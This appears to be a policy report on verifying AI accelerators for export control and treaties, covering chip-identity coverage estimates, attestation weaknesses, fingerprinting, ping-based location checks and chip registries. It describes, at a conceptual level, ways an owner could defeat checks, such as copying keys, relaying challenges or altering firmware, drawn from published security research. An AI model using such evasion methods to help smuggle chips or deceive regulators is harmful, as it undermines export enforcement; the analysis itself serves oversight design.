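The sales estimates are uncertain, and Epoch has the most confidence in its figures for Nvidia and the least in those for Amazon. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the methods. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides estimated revenue by estimated prices. For Google, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and models what each chip costs. For Amazon, it relies heavily on two large data centres that it follows through satellite images and Amazon's own statements. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates.

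The range is deliberately wide because every estimate is chosen to push the share in the same direction. The low figure for Blackwell's share, for example, combines the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval for Blackwell in every quarter with the top of the interval for every other chip. Epoch's table has no interval for Amazon, so the calculation uses 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips and 0.5 to 1 million older ones, as You and colleagues suggest.

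| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity, including probable cases | 61% | 51–72% |
| Outsider can verify, with confidential-computing mode | 59% | 49–70% |
| Outsider can verify in normal mode | 35% | 27–45% |
| Unknown status | 37% | 27–47% |

Errors in different quarters and companies would partly cancel out, so the true figures are probably closer to the middle. The chips whose status is unknown add more uncertainty than the sales errors do, since coverage would be 61% if none of them have signed identities and 98% if all of them do.

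The calculation also treats every H200 like an H100, because Epoch doesn't separate them, and every B300 like a B200, although Intel names only the B200. It counts chips as installed once they are sold, but new chips can wait months for a data centre, so Blackwell's share of the chips running in late 2025 was probably lower than 35%. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, but expects this to have little effect on the total because sales have grown so fast.

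The totals leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and the start-ups' accelerators. Epoch AI also counts zero sales for Nvidia data-centre GPUs outside its list of main models. Most of the missing chips have not been assessed for a signed identity, so including them would probably raise the unknown share a little.

### Counting chips instead of computing power

A chip registry needs one entry per chip, regardless of speed, and coverage is lower by chip count than by computing power. About 41% of the 20.7 million accelerators are Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, and only 12% are Blackwell. Another 54% are from the four companies whose chips have unknown status. The two measures differ because Google and Amazon have bought millions of less powerful chips. The average TPU in Epoch's table has just over half the computing power of an H100, while a B200 has about two and a half times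 the computing power of an H100.

The H20 matters more in a count of chips than in an estimate of computing power. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of them, a quarter of all Hopper GPUs, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e, so together they make up little more than 1% of total computing power. If an agency tracked Nvidia's chips in China, H20s would be one of the largest groups in its registry, but Nvidia's documents don't name the H20 as a chip whose identity an outsider can check.

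### How coverage has changed since

Blackwell's share has risen since late 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives sales for the whole fourth quarter of 2025 in the same unit: 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Putting these in place of Epoch's incomplete quarter brings the total to about 21 million by the end of the year. That agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e and roughly a quarter of the world total. (Amazon's quarter is well below the 388,000 in Epoch's January table, a reminder of how uncertain the Trainium figures are.)

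The extension to September 2026 is rougher. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. From 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, that rate gives:

5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 22 million H100e added in the first three quarters of 2026

The calculation assumes that Nvidia kept its 65.5% share of sales and sold only Blackwell GPUs.

| | Epoch's January table | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
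|---|---|---|---|
| Total, million H100e | 18 | 21 | About 43 |
| Hopper and Blackwell | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| Blackwell alone | 35% | 41% | 53% |
| Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | 37% | 35% | 35% |

One later figure supports the assumption of a steady mix. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which would be 22% of the 9 million estimated for the quarter, almost exactly Google's share at the end of 2025. Vera Rubin should change the mix little before October, because Nvidia had recognised no revenue from it by the end of July. Any H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 would lower Blackwell's share slightly.

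If these assumptions are roughly right, an inspector can now check about half of the world's AI computing power in normal operation, up from about a third a year earlier. The improvement comes almost entirely from new sales. The older GPUs are as hard to check as before, but make up a smaller share of a much larger total.

### Older GPUs

No one can add a fused identity to a finished chip that wasn't built for one. If an owner stored a key in an A100's driver or firmware, anyone who copied the key could sign as that GPU. A separate security chip would identify only the board, which is also the weakness of a TPM.

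Hopper GPUs, at least, already have the keys. Ampere GPUs don't, so inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, physical inspection or a fingerprint measured from the chip's own behaviour. The estimate includes about a million Ampere GPUs, not counting those Nvidia sold before 2022, and they account for less than 2% of its total computing power. A regulator concerned with the largest training runs could probably leave them out. They would cause more trouble for a registry meant to list every accelerator, since an owner could claim that a missing newer GPU was an old one without a key.

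### Chips that operators design for themselves

Google's and Amazon's chips make up more than a quarter of the computing power in the January table. Until recently, the two companies kept almost all of these chips in their own data centres and rented out time on them. A chip kept this way has no reseller or declared buyer, so a certificate would do little to catch the kind of diversion alleged in the Supermicro case. A regulator would instead need to find out whether the operator reports its chips honestly.

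You et al. estimate that two Amazon data-centre campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, roughly half of all those deployed by the end of 2025. Outsiders can see campuses of that size in satellite images and compare them with the company's statements. But they would need device identities or an inspection to tell whether a few thousand chips have left the building.

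Google now sells TPU systems to other companies. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Anthropic alone wanted at least one million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025, and that Meta is another large customer. A TPU in a customer's own data centre can be resold or moved like an Nvidia GPU, and Google's records of its own servers may no longer cover it. A regulator would need to know whether each TPU has its own key and whether Google will publish the root certificate. The same questions will apply to OpenAI's first chip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping it by the time of its third-quarter results.

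Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, including most of the in-house chips and many of Nvidia's. A regulator could therefore reach most of the installed capacity by dealing with these five American companies. Signed identities would matter most for the rest, which belongs to many smaller owners and is likely to pass through more resellers.

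### Chinese accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips may or may not carry a signed identity. Any certificate from Huawei would chain to Huawei's own root, so an outside verifier would have to trust Huawei. Nvidia, AMD and Intel can neither certify the chips nor revoke their certificates.

Without such certificates, even the number of Ascend chips is disputed. You et al. cite estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 (US Department of Commerce) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). They consider the higher figure more credible and suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had also used processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls.

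How much this gap matters depends on what the registry is for. An agency that enforces US export licences is mainly concerned with American chips that reach China, and those from the Hopper generation onwards probably have Nvidia certificates. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's share of the total was about 4% in the January table, so imported chips probably account for much of the rest. An international agreement to limit total computing power would also have to count Huawei's Ascend chips, which would require Huawei's cooperation or inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

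## Can a device identity be copied or presented by another machine?

A device identity can be copied, and another machine can present it. A valid signature on a fresh nonce proves that somebody with access to the chip's key answered the challenge, but it doesn't prove that the chip is inside the machine under inspection. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted keys from them, and in 2025 they got one GPU's report accepted for a different machine. Nobody has publicly reported extracting an Nvidia GPU's identity key.

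### Three ways to cheat a check

Suppose an agency has registered GPU 70412 at a particular data centre. A dishonest owner could pass later checks in three ways:

- **Copied key.** The owner extracts the GPU's key and puts it on an ordinary computer, which then signs every challenge. The GPU can be anywhere.
- **Relayed reply.** The key stays in the GPU, which the owner has sent abroad. A computer at the registered site forwards each challenge to the GPU and returns its genuine signature.
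- **Altered firmware.** The GPU is where it should be and uses its own key, but modified firmware puts false statements in its reports.

The usual defences catch different kinds of cheating. The table adds the replay of an old reply for comparison:

| Deception | Nonce | Measurements | Binding the GPU's report to the CPU's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reply sent again | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the binding includes something fresh |
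| Copied key | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Relayed reply | Missed | Missed | Caught if the GPU is outside the bound machine and the CPU's key is safe |
| Altered firmware | Missed | Caught, unless the attacker controls the code that measures it | Missed |

Measurements don't expose a copied key, because a forger can fill an invented report with the approved values that Nvidia publishes. They don't expose a relayed report either, because its measurements are true and come from a GPU with approved firmware. Even when the concern is altered firmware, a mismatch is only a reason to investigate, since Nvidia's own memory repair can cause one.

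A copied key does more damage to a registry than a relay does. In a relay, each GPU can prove only its own identity and has to stay switched on and connected, so the agency would have the right number of GPUs but the wrong location. An owner with a copied key could keep a GPU offline, or sell it, while the agency kept counting it at its old address.

### What researchers have obtained

In 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server platforms. In some cases these included attestation keys, which let their holder sign reports as the original machine. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, so requiring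 the latest firmware would not have excluded those machines.

The public accounts are clearer about Intel's attestation keys than AMD's. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) reports that the recent attacks extracted attestation keys for Intel's SGX and also affected TDX, which relies on SGX to sign its quotes.

For the same money, the team also got one GPU's report accepted as evidence for a different machine, so a customer's AI work could run without any hardware protection. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 Ars Technica article, the GPU's report wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could use it for another machine without needing a key from the GPU.

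Researchers have also found that genuine chips might be made to run altered firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes flaws that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the part of an EPYC chip that signs attestation reports. That code might be able to falsify the reports. AMD released updates for several EPYC generations in December 2025.

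No one has publicly reported extracting an Nvidia identity key. This is only mildly reassuring because, although academic teams publish their successes, an owner evading export controls would keep quiet. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that an adversary with physical access and laboratory equipment could potentially extract a key, but they cite no case.

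A forger could also copy an identity without touching the chip if the signature method were weak. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

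### Why the vendors' answer doesn't help a regulator

AMD and Intel replied that such physical attacks fall outside their published threat models, the lists of attacks their products are supposed to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. AMD gave the same answer to an earlier physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

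Nvidia's threat model is different, including "basic" physical attacks but excluding "sophisticated" ones (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Nvidia aims to protect data on its way to and from the computer's memory, but leaves the protection of that memory to the CPU makers, who exclude the attacks that worked in 2025. Nvidia's promise for the whole machine is therefore limited by the CPU makers' narrower one.

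Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these systems are supposed to protect against physical access, since their purpose is to let customers use machines that someone else controls. Rezabek and colleagues defend a limited version of the vendors' position. A large cloud company guards its buildings, and it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. A customer who knows that a machine belongs to such a company has some reason to accept the risk.

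A regulator can't rely on that argument, because the company that has the chips may be the suspect. It can open the machines in private, practise on spare ones and take years. A buyer in a diversion as large as the alleged Supermicro one could easily afford a $1,000 tool. Updates offer little protection either, because an owner who extracted a machine's old keys still has the machine and could try to extract the new ones too.

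In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list several unsolved problems with relying on chips' own security features, including the use of chips in untrusted surroundings. They add that chipmakers appear to design most high-performance chips without precautions such as having leading outside experts try to attack them. Fixing a hardware flaw could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

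### Binding the GPU's report to the CPU's

A GPU's report would be harder to present from another machine if it were valid for only one. Verification services already collect CPU and GPU evidence together. *Composite Enclaves* (2020) proposed this idea for computers with several specialised processors. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software on clusters of servers, a single service checks a combined report from each server's CPU and GPUs.

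Putting two reports in one file doesn't show that they came from one machine. The combined token from Intel's service, for example, relies on two separate checks, and both could pass even if the GPU report came from a machine in another building.

A stronger design would tie both reports to the same encrypted session. When an Nvidia GPU starts in confidential-computing mode, its firmware and the driver in the protected virtual machine exchange public values and calculate a shared secret key from them. Call the virtual machine's public value *A* and the GPU's *B*. A bound check could then work as follows:

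1. The verifier sends a nonce *N* to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange *A* and *B* and set up their session.
3. The GPU signs its report: σ₁ = Sign(GPU attestation key, *N* ‖ GPU measurements ‖ H(*A* ‖ *B*)).
4. The CPU signs its own: σ₂ = Sign(CPU attestation key, virtual machine's measurements ‖ H(*N* ‖ *A* ‖ *B* ‖ GPU report)).
5. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that both reports refer to the same nonce and session.

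Step 4 can use a field that existing processors already include in their signed reports. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that a virtual machine can choose data for the processor to include in its report, and TDX has a 64-byte field for the same purpose. In step 3, the GPU has to add the session value itself, because any genuine GPU, including one in another country, would sign a value that the virtual machine sent as a nonce.

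The verifier still relies on the CPU's signature to know that a genuine protected virtual machine set up the session, so *C8s* calls the CPU the "trust anchor" in this arrangement. With a stolen CPU key, an ordinary computer could pose as that virtual machine and run the session with a real GPU. This is why the 2025 team could undermine Nvidia's check without breaking into a GPU.

Binding also requires confidential-computing mode on both chips. Nvidia's check for Blackwell GPUs in normal mode is more convenient for a regulator, but it involves no protected virtual machine, so there is no CPU report to bind to. An owner who shipped the whole server abroad would pass a bound check, because the CPU and GPU would still be together.

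Rezabek and colleagues try to close that last gap by adding the server's TPM. Their verifier compares the measurements in an Intel TDX quote with those in a TPM report, and accepts them only if both describe the same virtual machine on the same host. The cloud company certifies the TPM, so a match indicates that the machine belongs to that company's data centres. They built a version on Google Cloud and judged the extra computation practical. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough measurements after start-up for the same comparison.

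This could help an agency that trusts Google and wants to know whether a tenant's work really runs there. It wouldn't help against a dishonest operator, because the design treats the data centre's owner as trusted.

### Evidence of tampering

Seals and enclosures protect the key by making it hard to reach the chip unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an enclosure that, if broken, disables the chip inside. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years. Some versions could be added to existing chips if inspectors had brief physical access. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident security cameras to watch the chips' surroundings.

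The choice between an enclosure that disables the chip when opened and a simple seal affects how soon a regulator learns of tampering. A disabled chip will miss its next remote check, but the regulator won't learn of a broken seal until somebody visits. The enclosure also carries a risk for the owner, because a clumsy repair could disable expensive hardware.

The 2025 results suggest that protecting only the GPU would not be enough. The researchers got their keys from the host computer, so an enclosure would also have to cover the CPU and its memory. Technicians sometimes need to replace those parts. An enclosure would not stop a relay, because an owner can move a sealed server without opening it, so a regulator would also need evidence of location.

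### Fingerprinting the silicon

No two chips are made exactly alike, and software can use some of the measurable differences as a fingerprint. This kind of fingerprint has no stored key to steal. Tee and Happel's program makes a GPU's many processing units compete to read and increment a shared counter. It records the order in which they reach the counter, which varies from one GPU to another.

If a GPU had only one fingerprint, its owner could save it and send it again after moving the GPU. Tee and Happel therefore start the program with a random number, the seed, which changes the delays in the race and thus the fingerprint. Before a GPU is sold, a trusted party would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Each later check would use a different one of these seeds.

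Tests of the program used 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3–99.5%). Running each check twice and keeping the better match raised this to 100% (98.5–100%).

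These are good results for 24 GPUs, all of the same model, but a registry might contain 100,000, with many more near matches. An inspector who expects a particular GPU could compare the reply with that GPU's record alone. The inspector would then have to decide how close a match must be, and Tee and Happel don't report error rates for such a threshold. They also don't establish whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes of temperature.

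Registration looks practical. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, and recording eight 2.9-second runs for each seed would take about 100 minutes per GPU. But the recording has to happen before the owner gets the chip, or under supervision afterwards. Tee and Happel also suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who learned to imitate one would fail on the next. The trusted party would also have to record every GPU's response to those programs in advance.

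A fingerprint doesn't stop a relay by itself, because the real GPU abroad can produce the right answer. Tee and Happel therefore also measure how quickly the answer arrives, which is a harder problem. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the owner could shorten the 2.9-second run by 1%, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough for a signal to reach a GPU 2,900 kilometres away and return. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could speed up the program or simulate the GPU, and they call for attempts to break the method before anyone relies on it.

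### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure a different property, the time that each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. They combine a summary of these times with network measurements in a small file that anyone can check without a GPU. An ordinary cloud tenant can run the test, with no help from Nvidia or the cloud company. The abstract reports 100% accuracy in separating GPUs, but that figure comes from a much easier test than Tee and Happel's:

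| | Tee and Happel | Alpay and Alpay |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the identity test | 24 H200s | One RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000 |
| Result | 98.8% with one run, 100% with two | 100% of 358 processing units matched to the right GPU |
| Told apart GPUs of the same model | Yes | Not tested |
| New challenge for each check | Yes, a seed | None in the published formula |

The RTX 5090 has 170 active processing units and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, so a program could tell the two apart by counting. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that testing two different products can't show whether the method separates GPUs of the same model, and they cite earlier research for the claim that it does. Their evidence of stability is better, though it comes from one GPU in one session. During six hours at full load, the RTX 5090's pattern stayed almost identical, with a correlation above 0.9997 with the first measurement.

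The study is more convincing on whether a GPU is the advertised model. Across three generations, the V100's memory behaved as a single unit, the H200's processing units split into two groups of 66, and the B200's split into two groups of 74. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes testing the model by tiny rounding differences in calculations. Either test could reveal an older GPU in place of a B200, but the rounding test can't distinguish one B200 from another.

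Alpay and Alpay also tested whether connection timings could verify the B200's location. They timed connections to the GPU from 169 internet probes around the world and, after discarding one impossible reading, placed it within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. This test ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. A cruder test, which timed connections outwards from a rented machine, ruled out only 9 of 11.

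The method suits a tenant better than a regulator. Tenants run the program themselves and want a true answer, while a regulator would rely on the suspected owner to run it. Because the pattern is very stable and the formula includes no random challenge, the owner could record the pattern once and resubmit it after the GPU was gone. Alpay and Alpay present the certificate as a check on cooperative hosts, and consider signed attestation stronger wherever a GPU supports it.

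## What would chip governance need that the certificates leave out?

A regulator who wants to control where AI chips go needs to know who has each chip, whether it is still at its approved site, and whether any chips are missing. The vendors' certificates identify devices but contain almost none of this information, and they couldn't contain most of it, because owners and locations change after the vendor signs them. A regulator would have to combine the certificates with a chip registry, repeated checks on each chip and some physical inspections.

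### The needs and the fields

An agency enforcing export licences wants to match each chip with a licensed buyer and site. A body verifying a treaty on AI computing power might care less about individual owners. It would need to know each country's total and which chips work together, since the largest training runs use many thousands of connected chips.

The table compares these needs with the vendors' certificates and accompanying signed reports. The AMD and Intel columns cover server processors, so only the Nvidia column applies to AI accelerators.

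| What a verifier wants to know | Nvidia GPU | AMD EPYC | Intel server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which individual chip is it? | Supplied | Supplied by the VCEK; absent from the VLEK | Partly supplied: identifies the machine |
| Which model and performance class? | Partly supplied: chip design | Partly supplied: product generation | Partly supplied: processor family and model |
| Who owns it? | Absent | Partly supplied: the VLEK names a cloud provider | Absent |
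| Which licence covers it? | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Where is it? | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Which cluster is it in? | Partly supplied: links within a server | Absent | Absent |
| Does it still exist? | Partly supplied: a fresh signature | Partly supplied: a fresh signature | Partly supplied: a fresh signature |
| Are all the chips accounted for? | Absent | Absent | Absent |

AMD's certificates come closest to naming an owner, but none contains both that information and the chip's identity. An agency that wanted both would have to ask the provider for a signature made with the chip's VCEK and keep its own record of who sent it.

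The model is easier to fill in, because a registry could permanently store each chip's product name from the maker's sales records.

Verifying which cluster a chip is in is harder, because operators rearrange their servers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an approach in which systems constantly contact their neighbours. The replies show which systems are together but not where they are, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This would help against someone who removes a few servers from a large site, but not against a smuggler who diverts an entire order before installation, because the servers could first connect to one another at the destination.

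### Chips that never answer

Suppose an agency has licensed 1,000 GPUs to one company and receives valid signatures from 940. The other 60 might be broken, in a storeroom, at a site without an internet connection, or in another country. The agency can't use the certificates to find out, because a GPU sends nothing until somebody runs software on its server and passes the GPU a challenge.

To account for every chip of a given type, the agency would need this sum:

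missing = made − unsold − confirmed with an owner − proven destroyed

The maker's factory and sales records supply the first two terms on the right, and signed replies supply the third. The last term needs physical evidence. An owner who had sold 60 GPUs could say that they had burnt out, and the agency might then ask to see them. But a burnt-out GPU can't sign anything, so an inspector would have to rely on the serial number on its label.

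### How chips have reached China

The number of missing chips is probably large. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites a later estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, or about 225,000 a year. Researchers have to extrapolate such totals from the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, and nobody knows what fraction of all smuggling those represent. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

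In an ordinary sale, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these companies can help smugglers by diverting it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes to Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

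In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto replica servers before a government inspection. An inspector who required each GPU to sign a fresh challenge would have caught this, but only if the servers were switched on and the inspector had a list of the device identities that should be there. The defendants could still have tried to forward the challenges to the real GPUs.

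*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes a simpler method. According to Reuters, US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments, sometimes inside Dell and Supermicro servers. A tracker can reveal a shipment's route until somebody finds and removes it, but agents have to decide in advance which shipments are suspicious.

### A licensed GPU is resold

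Suppose Nvidia sells a B200 GPU to a server maker, which sells it in a server to a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia. The US export licence covers only that company and its data centre. A year later, the cloud company sells the server to a trading firm without reporting the sale, and the trading firm ships it to Shenzhen, China.

| Who | Certificates alone | With a registry | With monthly check-ins as well |
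|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Knows which server maker bought the GPU | Can also see its declared owner and site | Learns of a missed check, if it runs the checks |
| Cloud company | Knows that it sold the server | Has to report the sale or leave a false record | Has to explain why the GPU stopped answering |
| Customs | Sees a declared type and value of goods | Can look up a serial number, if the label is genuine | Can search for GPUs already listed as missing |
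| Regulator | Learns nothing | Knows who should have the GPU | Learns within a month that something is wrong |

If a GPU is sold to a buyer in Shenzhen, the certificates alone leave no record of the sale. The buyer can run Nvidia's check, and the GPU will pass because it is genuine and its firmware is approved. The certificate would then mainly protect the buyer from a counterfeit. Nvidia's cloud verifier would receive an internet address with the request, but the buyer could hide their location by sending the request through a computer in Malaysia.

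Customs officers handle boxed servers with no power, so they can't challenge the GPUs inside, but they can find discrepancies in trade totals. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference strongly suggests smuggling, but it doesn't identify any individual GPU or seller.

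A registry makes the cloud company answerable for the GPU. The regulator could refuse a planned sale before the server left Johor, but only if the company reported it. If the company kept quiet, the registry would go on listing the GPU in its data centre. The record becomes useful when the GPU turns up somewhere else, for instance in a seized shipment. The regulator can then trace it to the last declared owner and ask what happened to that owner's other GPUs.

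Monthly check-ins would detect smuggling without relying on luck. After the sale, a smuggled GPU either stops responding or responds from Shenzhen, so the regulator can start investigating within weeks. But the regulator still wouldn't know where a silent GPU had gone, and it would have many innocent cases to work through. If 1% of a million registered GPUs missed a check each month because of faults and maintenance, that would produce about 10,000 false leads. If another 2,000 GPUs were missing because they had been smuggled, one lead in six would be real. An inspector could improve these odds by starting with buyers whose GPUs had stopped responding in large groups.

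An interviewee gave the same reasoning in Reuters reporting from 2025, saying location checks would separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from chips that warranted investigation.

### What proposals for a registry ask for

Chip governance would need a registry that links each chip's permanent identity key to its product name, serial number, owner, licence and approved site. The registry would also need the date of the chip's last valid reply and a way to close the record when the chip is destroyed. Keeping the owner and site correct after several resales would be the difficult part.

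*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends combining a central registry with location checks. A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but a regulator needs the registry to know whether the chip should be there. The registry also needs location checks, because an entry is only an owner's claim until someone checks it.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It warns of non-compliance and recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands many times. If each seller had to track only its own customers, the chain of reports would end at the first dishonest reseller. CSET suggests that the body could be the regulator,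 the chip designers or trusted third parties, a choice that raises conflicts of interest.

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location checks estimate where a chip is from how quickly it answers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains the arrangement. Trusted computers called landmark servers, in data centres around the world, send signals to AI chips and time the replies. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

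*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance from the landmark, *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. If the landmark is in Singapore and the GPU in Johor replies in 1.5 milliseconds, then:

*d* ≤ 200,000 × 0.0015 / 2 = 150 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. (A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 kilometres per second, in case the owner has a radio link. The limit for the Johor reply then rises to 225 kilometres.)

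The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A distant chip therefore can't appear close, although a nearby chip can appear distant if its traffic takes a roundabout route. A verifier can reduce such false alarms by sending many pings and using the fastest reply.

Satellite positioning is far more precise but easier to fake, because the owner controls the receiver and can feed it false signals. AI Frontiers adds that the signals often can't get through data centre walls.

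The calculation gives the distance to whatever answered, so the answer has to prove that it came from the right chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the chip replying with its authenticated identity, and reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100. In practice, the landmark would send a nonce, and the GPU would sign it with a key certified by Nvidia. The check works only if that key exists nowhere else:

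| What answers the landmark in Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU in Johor | About 1 millisecond | Passes, correctly |
| The GPU in Shenzhen | About 26 milliseconds | Fails |
| A computer in Johor that forwards the nonce to the GPU in Shenzhen | About 26 milliseconds | Fails |
| A computer in Johor with a copy of the GPU's key | About 1 millisecond | Passes, wrongly |

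Timing therefore exposes a relayed reply but not a copied key, which is why Tee and Happel want to use a hardware fingerprint instead.

The time the GPU takes to compute the signature also counts as distance unless the verifier subtracts it. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the honest GPU in Johor would answer after 21.5 milliseconds and the limit would grow to 2,150 kilometres, far enough to include the Chinese island of Hainan. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then a GPU that signed faster than usual could be farther away than it appeared, as could one that ran the fingerprinting faster. Fast, predictable signing therefore matters more for measuring distance than for ordinary attestation.

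### Nvidia's location tool

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that its fleet-monitoring software could show which country a GPU was operating in. Customers could choose whether to install it, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, and Wccftech reported that Nvidia had already demonstrated the technology in private. The software became Fleet Intelligence, which also checks the integrity of Blackwell GPUs.

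On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, at "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, Nvidia had sold about 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by late 2025, so the tool covers little more than 1% of them. The requirement could raise this share quickly, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date, no list of GPU models and no penalty for companies that decline.

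Outsiders also can't yet judge how hard the tool is to deceive. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool combines server data with communication delays. The result is as strong as the ping check described above if Nvidia times a reply that the GPU itself has signed. But if Nvidia times messages from the monitoring software, an owner might run that software in Johor and keep the GPUs elsewhere. This matters most for Hopper GPUs, which Nvidia monitors through the service but doesn't attest, so no documented signature supports their reported location.

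Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it doesn't consider the software sufficient. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry would have to work with the government.

Even an exact location wouldn't reveal who was using the GPU. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued rules in November 2026 to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. To check compliance after the sale, BIS would need the cloud companies' customer records as well as the chips' locations.

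### CSET's assessment

CSET has made the most detailed public comparison of ways to locate exported chips. Its researchers considered five kinds of method: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. The last group includes satellite positioning, estimates based on network connections, and pings. They judged each method by four criteria:

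- **Verifiability:** whether the regulator can confirm the result.
- **Accuracy:** whether the result is close enough to the chip's true location.
- **Security:** whether the method withstands attempts to cheat it.
- **Repeatability:** whether the regulator can use it again and again.

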